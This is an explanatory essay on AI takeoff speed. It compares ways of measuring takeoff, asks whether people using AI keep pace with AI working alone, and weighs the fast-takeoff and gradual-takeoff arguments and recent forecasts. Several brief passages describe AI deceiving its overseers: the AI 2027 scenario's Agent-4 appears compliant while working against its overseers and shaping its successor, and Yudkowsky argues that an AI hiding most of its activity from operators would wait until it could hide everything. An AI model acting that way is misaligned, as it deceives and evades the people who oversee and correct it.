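# AI takeoff speed and whether people using AI can keep pace

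## What takeoff speed and keeping pace mean

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Its usual starting point is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can do. It ends with superintelligence, AI much better than the best people at nearly all of that work. Takeoff speed is how quickly this happens, and it matters mostly because it affects how much people could get done in the meantime. Tom Davidson, who studied the question for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, points out in the *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) that a faster takeoff leaves less time between the first clear evidence of danger and the point of no return. It also leaves less time for a leader's advances to spread to rivals.

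Some writers expect a fast takeoff and others a gradual one. Some think institutions will set the pace whatever AI can do, and others think people who use AI can improve their own abilities fast enough to keep up with it. Much of this disagreement is real, but part of it comes from people using "takeoff", "slow" and "keeping up" to mean different things.

### When it starts and how fast it goes

Forecasters use "timelines" to mean when powerful AI will arrive, which is a separate question from how fast events move afterwards. AGI could arrive next year and change little for decades, or arrive in 2060 and transform the world by 2061.

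Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, argues that people now confuse AGI timelines with takeoff speed more than they used to. A decade ago, people disagreed about whether AGI might be twenty years away or more than a hundred. Today even people who doubt that AI is very dangerous often expect AGI within ten years, so the two sides sound as if they agree. But many of the doubters think AI will then take a very long time to transform the world. This is partly a matter of definition. Cotra notes that the people who expect AGI soonest tend to mean a weaker form of it, and takeoff is longer when measured from a weaker starting point.

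AGI's arrival date and takeoff speed influence each other. Cotra expects a slower takeoff to go with a later start. Davidson finds that, for any fixed difficulty of building AGI, a slower takeoff means AGI comes sooner, because useful early systems have been speeding up the research for years. Both can be right, because Davidson's result holds difficulty fixed. If AGI is very hard to build, it will probably come late and the last stretch will be long as well.

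### A smooth curve can be steep

A continuous takeoff, meaning one without sudden jumps, can still be fast, though people often assume it would be slow. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous because every point is only slightly higher or lower than the point a millimetre away, but is still very steep. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson gave about a 15% chance that AI would go from doing a fifth of all mental tasks to doing all of them in under a year, even assuming that progress has no sudden jumps.

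The term "slow takeoff" has added to the confusion because for years it meant a smooth takeoff. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, the blogger Raemon argues that if AI helps with AI research all along the way, progress stays smooth and may take less calendar time than if the help comes only at the end. Raemon prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp".

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map arguments about AI risk, distinguishes three things that "fast" can mean. A discontinuity is a very large and sudden jump above the earlier trend. An intelligence explosion is a loop in which AI improves AI until progress is close to vertical over a wide range. The paper defines takeoff speed as how fast the economy grows once the technology has matured. Someone can expect fast growth without expecting the other two. As the project interprets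 him, the economist Robin Hanson expects neither a discontinuity nor an intelligence explosion, but still expects the economy to double every few weeks or months. World output now takes about two decades to double.

In terms of keeping pace, a takeoff is fast if it is too short for people and institutions to adjust while it happens. It is gradual if weaker AI changes the world substantially before much stronger AI arrives. A takeoff can be both. Weaker AI could transform the world over three years before much stronger AI appeared, and three years could still be too short for a parliament or a school system to adjust.

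### Four ways to measure it

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff speed by the clock time from human-level AI to superintelligence. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists Bostrom's ranges as minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. These ranges don't cover a takeoff that lasts a few weeks. Other writers also use clock time but set different thresholds. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a takeoff fast if it lasts months and slow if it lasts years.

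Recent work has shortened the timescales further. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed, a figure from the AI Futures Project's forecasters. The period runs from a model that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A companion analysis, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), uses 36 months as its slow case, though this would be a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definition.

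Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even a "slow" takeoff would be extraordinary, since doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. This economic test needs no definition of intelligence and uses a quantity that statisticians already track. AI Impacts searched the historical record for cases in which output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over four times as long, and found them only before 3000 BC.

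Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, can fail to reflect what AI is able to do. Davidson gives two reasons. Economic signs may not appear until long after AI has become dangerous. Mental work is also only one input to output; building a house, for example, takes physical work too. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited mental labour raises GDP only about fourfold if machinery and technology stay fixed.

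GDP can also mislead in the other direction, as *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* explains. AI begins as a tiny share of the economy, so even rapid growth in AI barely affects total output until late. Suppose AI accounts for 1% of world output and quadruples every year, while everything else grows by 3% a year. After three years, total output is up 72%. It has not quite doubled over the four years ending then, but it more than doubles in the next year. This counts as a fast takeoff under Christiano's test, even though AI's growth rate never changed.

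Davidson's preferred measure starts earlier than Bostrom's. It runs from AI that could readily automate 20% of mental tasks to AI that could automate 100%, with each task weighted by what people earned doing it in 2020. In the summary on Open Philanthropy's site, "readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes to their workflows, and could make them within a year if they prioritised it. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone now doing those tasks. Davidson admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary. Five percent might reflect a single success such as self-driving cars, and by 50% the world might already look very different. The measure ends at AGI, about where Bostrom's begins, so one person's three-year takeoff and another's nine-month takeoff can be consecutive parts of the same forecast.

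Cotra finds AGI and superintelligence too ill-defined to date, so she looks at progress in physical technology instead. She asks how many years of progress, at the average pace of the past twenty years, fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft will make in each calendar year once AI can do all their intellectual work. On the classic fast view, AI improves itself for some months while physical technology barely improves, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive within months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, AI still speeds up its own improvement, but only by automating physical work too, including factories, and the world becomes unrecognisable over several years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect physical technology to keep making about one year of progress per calendar year, which would mean no takeoff.

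Cotra's yardstick has a practical advantage because it relates to how much change people would have to absorb. With it, we can ask whether a society could cope with ten years of new technology every year. Its weakness is that there is no agreed index of progress across those fields, so people would disagree about what the "old pace" was.

In one imagined future, different measures of takeoff speed give dates years apart. AI can readily automate 20% of mental tasks in January 2030 and all of them in January 2033, and it is superintelligent by October 2033. But regulation, caution and resistance from workers keep it from taking over nearly all the tasks it could do until 2042. The need for laboratories and factories also delays new inventions. World output doubles between 2034 and 2038, and doubles within a single year for the first time in 2042. The early dates roughly follow guesses in Davidson's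 post that AI would take about three years to gain these capabilities and about ten to be deployed, provided that people manage to keep its aims in line with their own.

| Measure | Reading in this future | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time from human level to superintelligence | 9 months | Moderate for Bostrom, fast for Cotton-Barratt and Ord |
| Time from 20% to 100% of mental tasks | 3 years | Davidson's middle guess |
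| Years of old-pace technology per calendar year | About 2 in 2034, rising to 20 by 2042 | Slow for Cotra |
| Christiano's doubling test | Four-year doubling comes first | Slow |

An engineer at an AI company would remember the takeoff as happening in a single year, 2033, while a civil servant would remember it as a hard decade. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct.

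### Keeping pace with what?

The usual test of whether people are keeping up compares a person who uses AI with the same person without it. The uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies that person's useful work. Davidson measures it for whole groups. If people and AI together make as much progress in a month as 1,000 people would have made without AI, their output is 1,000 worker-equivalents, and if only 500 people did the work, the uplift is 2. Davidson also suggests measuring takeoff speed by how long uplift takes to climb from 2 to 10. A rising uplift can therefore be a sign of augmentation (raising what people can do by giving them AI), but it can equally well be a sign that AI is pulling away from them.

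The ratio leaves out AI working alone. Suppose a job has ten equally long steps and a person can finish one job a day. AI learns to do nine of the steps almost instantly but cannot do the last. A person with AI now finishes ten jobs a day, while AI alone finishes none. Then a new model learns to do the last step. AI alone can now finish as many jobs as the available computers allow, say a thousand a day, while a person who still does the last step by hand finishes ten.

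That person's uplift rose from one to ten and never fell, yet the person ended up a hundred times behind. If *H* is the output of a person unaided, *P* that of a person using AI and *A* that of AI alone, uplift is *P/H*, but keeping pace depends on *P/A*. When *P/A* is above one, the person still adds something. At exactly one, the person adds nothing. Below one, the person reduces the output, perhaps by slowing the work down or overruling correct answers. The person can always restore the output by stepping aside and letting the AI work alone, but then no longer contributes to it.

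*A* is hard to measure while people and AI still depend on each other. Davidson gives a simplified example in which output equals the number of people multiplied by the number of AIs, so crediting either with a share makes no sense. It is cleaner to run the AI without the person, on the same task and with the same computing budget, and count finished work. In the example above, counting steps would have put AI at 90% even though it could not complete a single job.

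### Who does the absorbing

AI provides no uplift until somebody has learned to use it. Absorption is the process by which people and organisations learn to use a capability and change their work to benefit from it. The absorption lag is the time from when the capability first exists to when people get that benefit, and it depends heavily on who the people or organisations are.

An individual can start using AI in an afternoon. Sarma and colleagues note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. But signing up is easier than learning which tasks to hand over and how to check the results.

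To keep pace with AI, a firm has to change how its people work together. Davidson observes that in most jobs the tasks depend on one another and are set up for one person who has the full context, so automating a fifth of a job means rearranging the rest. Businesses have typically needed decades for that kind of change. A firm whose employees all use AI every day may therefore have adapted little to it if work still goes through the same meetings and approvals.

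An AI laboratory differs from other adopters because it builds the tool it is adopting. Its staff know the model before anyone else does, and they use what they gain from it to make the next one. Davidson expects some lag even there, but a short one, because regulation should restrict AI research less than the wider economy, and a laboratory has strong reasons to use its best systems on its own problems and may even prefer this to selling them. The laboratory's lag helps determine how quickly AI improves, while the lags of individuals and firms determine how soon everyone else benefits. Sarma and colleagues warn that if the laboratory's lag is short and the others are long, people outside the laboratories may see little of the change until the companies choose to deploy it.

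## The case for a fast takeoff

The best-known argument for a fast takeoff comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.

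Good added that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge quotes this condition in *Technological Singularity*. Good also thought people would probably build the machine before the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his guess that the machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry has held up well.

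His argument explains how the loop could start, but it doesn't rule out that each machine produces only a slightly better successor, with the gains shrinking until they no longer matter.

### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to work out what would fill this gap. He starts with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in 1942. The reaction in a reactor depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. It dies away if *k* is below one and grows if *k* is above one.

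Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. The doubling was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late. Without them, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*. So the speed of growth depends on how long each cycle takes as well as on the return from each cycle.

Yudkowsky thinks both factors matter for AI too, though he doesn't claim that minds behave like uranium. An AI that improves by rewriting its own software, or by renting more computers, can reinvest its gains within hours or days. If it has to wait for new chip factories, each cycle takes years. Yudkowsky points out that a return of 0.1% in one hour is far better than a hundredfold return in one year, if the gains can be reinvested each time. The hourly return compounds to more than 6,000-fold in a year.

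Yudkowsky's main evidence for a high return on each cycle is human evolution. If intelligence got much harder to improve as it rose, each step from early hominids to modern humans should have taken far longer than the last, and the fossil record doesn't show that pattern. He also argues that economic history is a poor guide, because people have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers in almost everything except their own brains, which still run at the same speed and have about the same design. AI could reinvest its gains in the equivalent of its brain.

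From this, Yudkowsky predicts a "bottleneck or breakthrough", in which a mind that tries to improve itself without help either stalls or takes off, with only a narrow range in between. The evolutionary evidence is thin, as he partly admits, because the most impressive gains all come from one species. His prediction also assumes a mind working without help, but for years AI has improved through the joint work of people and AI. The prediction gives little indication of how long that stage lasts.

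### Bostrom's ratio

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reduces the question to a fraction:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system smarter, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The equation relating them is true by definition, so the argument is about what happens to each near human level.

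Bostrom expects optimisation power to rise when a system close to human level attracts money and talent. He expects it to rise much more after what he calls the crossover, when the system itself supplies most of the effort that improves it. If people supply 100 units of effort and AI supplies one, doubling the AI's contribution raises the total only from 101 to 102. If AI instead supplies 400 units, doubling its contribution raises the total from 500 to 900, which speeds up the next improvement by 80%.

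He also suggests that recalcitrance may fall. One missing insight might make everything else work, a project could buy far more hardware, and a system that had just learned to read well could quickly absorb the whole internet. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, though he doesn't exclude a slow one.

*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, calls this case weak. One objection is that developers would use any easy gains from having an AI read more or run on more hardware on the way to human level, so few would remain afterwards. Events have supported this objection, since language models were trained on much of the internet long before they could do research. The case then depends on the rise in optimisation power, and Bostrom gives no estimate of where the crossover lies.

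In a hypothetical example from the guide, Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working time on searches. The change saves them only 0.05% of their time, so it barely speeds up their next improvement. A tool has to take over a large part of its makers' work before improving it speeds up the next improvement much.

### A takeoff inside the laboratory

The case now is that AI has begun to take over that much of its developers' work. On 28 September 2026, 22 authors published a warning about this. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, along with OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) says they wrote in a personal capacity.

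Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues (2026) begin *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* with the size of the workforce. Only a few thousand people now do frontier AI research. A company with an AI as good as its best researchers could run many copies at once, and the authors estimate that this would add the equivalent of millions of researchers. These would help build a better model, and every copy could then switch to it without years of training. The authors note that the share of R&D that AI does at Anthropic with only high-level supervision had already risen from 1% to 26% in five months.

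The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research does not require the wider economy to adopt AI. The research takes place on computers inside a few companies, and its product is mostly software. Models could improve a hundredfold while hospitals and schools carried on as before. The only adoption delay that could slow the loop is the time labs take to start using new models themselves, which Davidson expects to be short.

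*"AI godfather" Hinton's first paper on recursive self-improvement* (Dong, 2026, in Chinese) reports that the warning also includes a numerical estimate. If AI did all AI research, and extra research effort kept yielding about as much progress as it has in the past, progress could become ten times faster after about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

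The authors don't treat an intelligence explosion as certain. They think several developments could prevent one, including limited computing power, diminishing returns, long training runs and research tasks that resist automation (Olson, 2026, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*). They argue for acting early on the grounds that an explosion would leave too little time to respond once it had begun.

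The claim that a takeoff needs no adoption is also more plausible over short periods. Laboratories buy their computers with money from customers and investors. A one-year takeoff could run mostly on machines a company already had, but over five years the company would need many more, and customers or investors would have to find AI useful enough to pay for them.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The most detailed account of how a fast takeoff might happen is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. *AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. During 2027, OpenBrain automates coding, then AI research, and then reaches superintelligence. A summary, *AI 2027 What Superintelligence Looks Like*, describes how the company's human staff gradually lose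 their role. A model named Agent-4 appears to comply with its overseers while working against them, and prepares to shape its successor, Agent-5. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the company slows down and one in which it races on.

*AI 2027* places the intelligence explosion in 2027 because its authors considered that the single most likely year, though they thought it more likely than not that the explosion would come later. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

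Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write *AI 2027*, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they revised to about 75% in July. They had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. At 65% of the predicted pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

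This is a respectable record for such specific predictions, but the predictions they graded all concern the period before the takeoff. The scenario is a fast takeoff because it claims that automated coding leads to superintelligence within about a year, and nothing that happened in 2025 could test that claim.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the story, has changed its dates a lot. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than its earlier model had. By April 2026 the dates were moving earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this as the point at which a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*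 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved their dates only slightly earlier.

The largest change came on 10 November 2026. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, work out that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. They now forecast two milestones:

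- A *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027. At this point a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- A *top-expert-dominating AI*, better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, has a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

The researcher milestone compares AI working alone with people who have no AI, not with people who use it. A company could therefore reach the milestone while people were still contributing to AI research.

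Lifland and colleagues reached the date in several ways:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point of general AI capability | July or December 2027 |
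| Davidson's simple model | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods rely on figures from one company. In August, even the most aggressive forecast from the group behind the earliest date gave less than a 4% chance of AI speeding progress up this much by November. The group got that date, February 2027, by keeping only the few runs of its model that matched what had happened. If the forecast was too low because something in the model is wrong, those runs have the same fault. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a slower pace in May, the date moved later.

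Others who follow the subject closely have given similar or somewhat lower odds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50% and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the default. Paul Christiano, whose doubling test has long been the standard definition of a slow takeoff, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

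In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil doubts that full automation is near, with a median estimate of 2040, but he still gives about a 20% chance, which is high for an event this large.

### Mathematics as a preview

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted that debate, changed sides during 2026. Early in the year he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects it by 2030, mainly because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 a leading model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems.

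The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI has learned to prove things but shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel agrees but draws the opposite conclusion, because AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He also thinks they matter less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand, so they often value a new concept more than an answer to an old question, whereas AI laboratories want recipes that make training cheaper or models better and don't much care why the recipes work. Solving thousands of well-specified problems would therefore help AI research a great deal, even though it would do little for mathematics.

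His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and friend of Patel's, argues that they could have invented it two years earlier, since many of them already knew the main ingredients. Patel thinks AI is especially good at this kind of discovery, which takes persistence and wide knowledge of neighbouring fields.

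In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers several critics, including a reader who uses AI every day at work and sees nothing like what Patel describes. Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and says that it can't edit his videos. But his argument only requires AI to be good at one narrow job, AI research, because better AI research improves AI in general.

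Cindy Wu's objection is harder to answer. She argues that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can improve on without gaming them, and that Patel skips this part. He replies that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.

Wu also asks where the training data will come from. Patel points to a study he commissioned with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, and that the data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially. Patel argues that people who know only machine learning can do this work, so an AI that knows only machine learning could do it too. But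 the study covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and Wu is also worried about the practice tasks and scoring rules that developers use later.

### From checkable problems to research judgement

A mathematician can give AI a precise statement, and a computer can check the proof conclusively with little compute. AI research has checks too, but many take a lot of time and compute. Finding out whether a new training method works at full scale can take weeks on thousands of chips, and many methods that help a small model do nothing for a large one. Much of a good researcher's skill is choosing which promising small results deserve a large test.

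AI could make up for poor choices by trying more things, if each experiment is cheap enough. Suppose one in ten of a good researcher's ideas works, but only one in a hundred of the AI's. The AI then needs ten times as many experiments for each success. If an experiment costs a few dollars, a million copies of the AI will still easily outdo the researcher. If it costs $10 million, the AI spends $1 billion on each success and the researcher spends $100 million. So Patel's argument is convincing for the part of AI research that people can test cheaply, and the pace of a takeoff depends on how large that part is.

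The transformer example doesn't help much here, because we already know which idea worked. A researcher in 2015 had many other plausible combinations to try. A fairer test would give AI only the knowledge and computing budget available in 2015, and count how many dead ends it followed before reaching the transformer.

A fast takeoff may not require AI with brilliant judgement, because enormous numbers of AIs with average judgement could be enough. In the typical run that Lifland and colleagues kept, AI had matched the judgement of a median researcher by September 2026. But the model calculates that level from the speed of progress, and nobody measured it directly.

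### What has to be true

The case for a fast takeoff depends on AI doing all of AI research, or close enough to all of it that people no longer slow it down. If people must still make one decision in ten, and those decisions take as long as they do now, the work speeds up at most tenfold. The case also depends on the AI workforce growing at least as fast as improvements become harder to find, and on there being enough computing power to test that workforce's ideas.

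A fast takeoff also requires advances in AI research to carry over to other fields. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the AI Futures Project assumes this step. People who expect a longer wait often accept that AI will automate AI research, but think progress will then stall for lack of data from other fields. METR's findings at Anthropic have no bearing on that. Patel's best reply is that advances in AI tend to spread. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also worked for images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code, and those models are now useful in many other fields. However, both advances spread to fields that already had plenty of data or ready ways to check an answer, so they are weaker evidence about work that has neither.

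The fifth and last assumption is that nobody stops the takeoff. If each assumption had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the whole case would have about a one-in-three chance. The real odds could be better, because the assumptions support one another. For example, an AI that was very good at research might also find ways to need less computing power. The last assumption depends on people's choices. Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 applies only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, and in the same post they call for an industry-wide pause.

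## The case for a gradual takeoff

In most accounts of a fast takeoff, one machine or one company improves so quickly that everyone else becomes irrelevant. Robin Hanson has argued since 2008 that this is the least believable part of these accounts. He expects AI to eventually speed up economic growth enormously, but he thinks better tools come from many people who each add a little, and that no single project can improve faster than all of them combined.

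### One project against the rest of the world

Hanson made this case in a blog debate with Yudkowsky, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He asks the reader to imagine being a venture capitalist considering a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that can improve one another. The company plans to keep the improvements to itself, use each round of tools to build the next, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

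The closest real case Hanson knows is that of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had understood the most powerful invention of his century years before almost anyone else, yet the tools didn't make his team radically productive, even at improving the tools. The team dispersed after he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

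Yudkowsky's answer was again about reinvestment: Engelbart could improve his software but not the people writing it.

By 2011 Hanson had narrowed the dispute to the size of the undiscovered insights about thinking in general. If there are a few huge ones, the first team to find one could build an AI that finds the next before anyone else does. Hanson thinks such huge insights are rare. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and that most successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale.

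This view has held up better than some of Hanson's others. He had hopes for Cyc, a project to give a computer a huge store of common knowledge, but *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges that Yudkowsky was plainly right to dismiss it. In 2014 Hanson still thought software might take centuries to rival people. But he also predicted that superintelligence would owe its abilities mainly to vast content and computing power, and only a little to new architecture, which is a fairly good description of how language models improved.

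In his 2014 reply to Bostrom, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares the lone AI project to a blacksmith in the year 1000 who forges "industry" by himself and waves it about in the town square. Bostrom compares his machine with a person who has the usual technology, which, Hanson points out, includes all the software on sale. If better software makes it easier to write software, it does so for everyone who can buy it. A project that shares nothing protects its lead but gives up the income it needs to grow.

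A company can partly avoid choosing between income and a lead by selling an older model and keeping its newest for its own research. The lead might be only three months, but at ten times today's pace, three months would bring as much progress as two and a half years do now. So Hanson's argument is strong against a sudden takeoff by a small, unknown team, but weaker against one by a handful of very rich companies that are already in front.

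### Almost as good, and earlier

Paul Christiano's version relies on fewer assumptions about how minds work. He set it out in a 2018 blog post, *Takeoff Speeds*, and defended it in a 2021 online exchange with Yudkowsky. He argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. It would be nearly as useful, so it would already have transformed the world. AGI would therefore arrive in a world where growth is already very high and strange things are happening.

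Christiano supports the case for a gradual takeoff with an economic argument. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train a less capable AI that could still transform the world, and earn enormous profits for six months. This assumes that an AI trained with half the money would have much of the usefulness of the more expensive one.

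Much of Christiano's post considers reasons takeoff might not be gradual. AI could be nearly useless until someone finds a missing ingredient, but he thinks few technologies have worked that way, and that past AI applications depended relatively little on single insights. There could also be a threshold of generality above which a system can learn anything. But if crossing it is so valuable, designers will accept slow, expensive systems to cross it as early as they can, and the first general systems will be weak. AI could also speed up its own development, but Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at self-improvement to come before AI that is great at it. He also expects people to be adding only a little to a process by the time they drop out of it entirely, so their departure won't suddenly speed it up.

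He also draws on economic history. *Hyperbolic growth*, another of his posts, lists how long world output took to double, starting from the year 0. The first doubling took 1,000 years and the next about 600. Later ones took 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last ending in 1975. On this reading, a takeoff resumes a very old acceleration. The doublings since 1975 fit this reading less well, because the first took 20 years and the second has taken longer still.

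### The doubling test with numbers

In Christiano's test, the four-year doubling of output has to end before the first one-year doubling begins. Otherwise any growing economy would pass, because output always at least doubles over a four-year period that ends with a one-year doubling.

Here are two invented economies, both starting at 100:

| Year | Gradual: growth | Gradual: output | Sudden: growth | Sudden: output |
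|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 105 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 10% | 116 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 20% | 139 | 4% | 110 |
| 4 | 30% | 180 | 5% | 116 |
| 5 | 45% | 261 | 7% | 124 |
| 6 | 70% | 444 | 10% | 136 |
| 7 | 110% | 933 | 150% | 341 |

In the gradual economy, output rises from 105 to 261 in the four years to the end of year 5, more than doubling, and it first doubles within a single calendar year in year 7. In the sudden economy, output rises only 29% in the four years before year 7, then multiplies by two and a half in year 7. The sudden economy's 10% growth in year 6 would astonish economists, but it is far too little to meet the test of doubling in four years.

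A gradual takeoff doesn't leave people much time either. Suppose each doubling of output takes half as long as the one before. After the four-year doubling comes a two-year doubling, and then the one-year doubling and all later ones fit into two more years. The test for a gradual takeoff also assumes considerable adoption, because output can't double unless people put the weaker AI to work.

### What a new AI has to beat

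If Christiano is right, a new AI would have to outdo people who already have the AI that came just before it. The usual picture of AGI overtaking humanity leaves out that earlier AI.

Suppose people without AI produce 60 units of research a year. This year's AI produces 40 alone, so people using it produce 100 in total. Next year's AI produces 80 alone, which is more than unaided people produce but less than the 100 that people produced with the previous model. In the third year, AI alone produces 160, more than the 140 that people produced with the second model. People using the third model produce 220, so they still add 60 units to what the AI produces alone.

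Adding the separate output of people and AI probably underestimates how long people using AI can keep pace. A reply to *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that the two will produce more together than that sum, though full automation may have large advantages too. But the pace of improvement matters more than either effect. If AI alone went from 40 to 400 in one year, it would pass both unaided people and people using AI in that year, and having last year's model would barely help people keep pace. Even with slower improvement, only people who use AI would get that help.

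In the 2021 exchange, Christiano applied the same idea to AI research. He argued that at some point AI would make people and AI together twice as good at improving AI. The next doubling of speed might take six months, and the one after that three. He expected AI's contribution to overtake people's when AI was about as fast as they are, and saw no reason why this should happen only once AI was doubling in ability every ten seconds.

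### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky criticized the 2018 post sharply and almost line by line. His own main forecast was that world output would grow at about 5% a year, with no period of 30% growth, until AI killed everyone within seconds.

His main objection is that a forerunner with 95% of the technology often has far less than 10% of the effect. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but cannot do a tenth of what it takes to reach the Moon. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, it was almost the same pile of uranium and graphite, but it produced little power. The Wright brothers' prototypes were not working aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. Thresholds can also lie in the AI's situation. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has a reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts, so a small gain in ability could produce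 a very large change in behaviour.

Christiano responds to the chimpanzee counterexample by arguing that evolution selected for survival and reproduction rather than usefulness, and that abilities not being selected for can change abruptly. AI developers do select for usefulness, so it should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replies that the counterexample still stands, because a fairly small change to an ape's brain made nuclear physics and spaceflight possible. Designs with that property therefore exist, and someone may come across one. Hanson attributes the human advantage to culture, which does little until a species has enough of it. In his account, knowledge then accumulates across generations without requiring a great leap in brain design.

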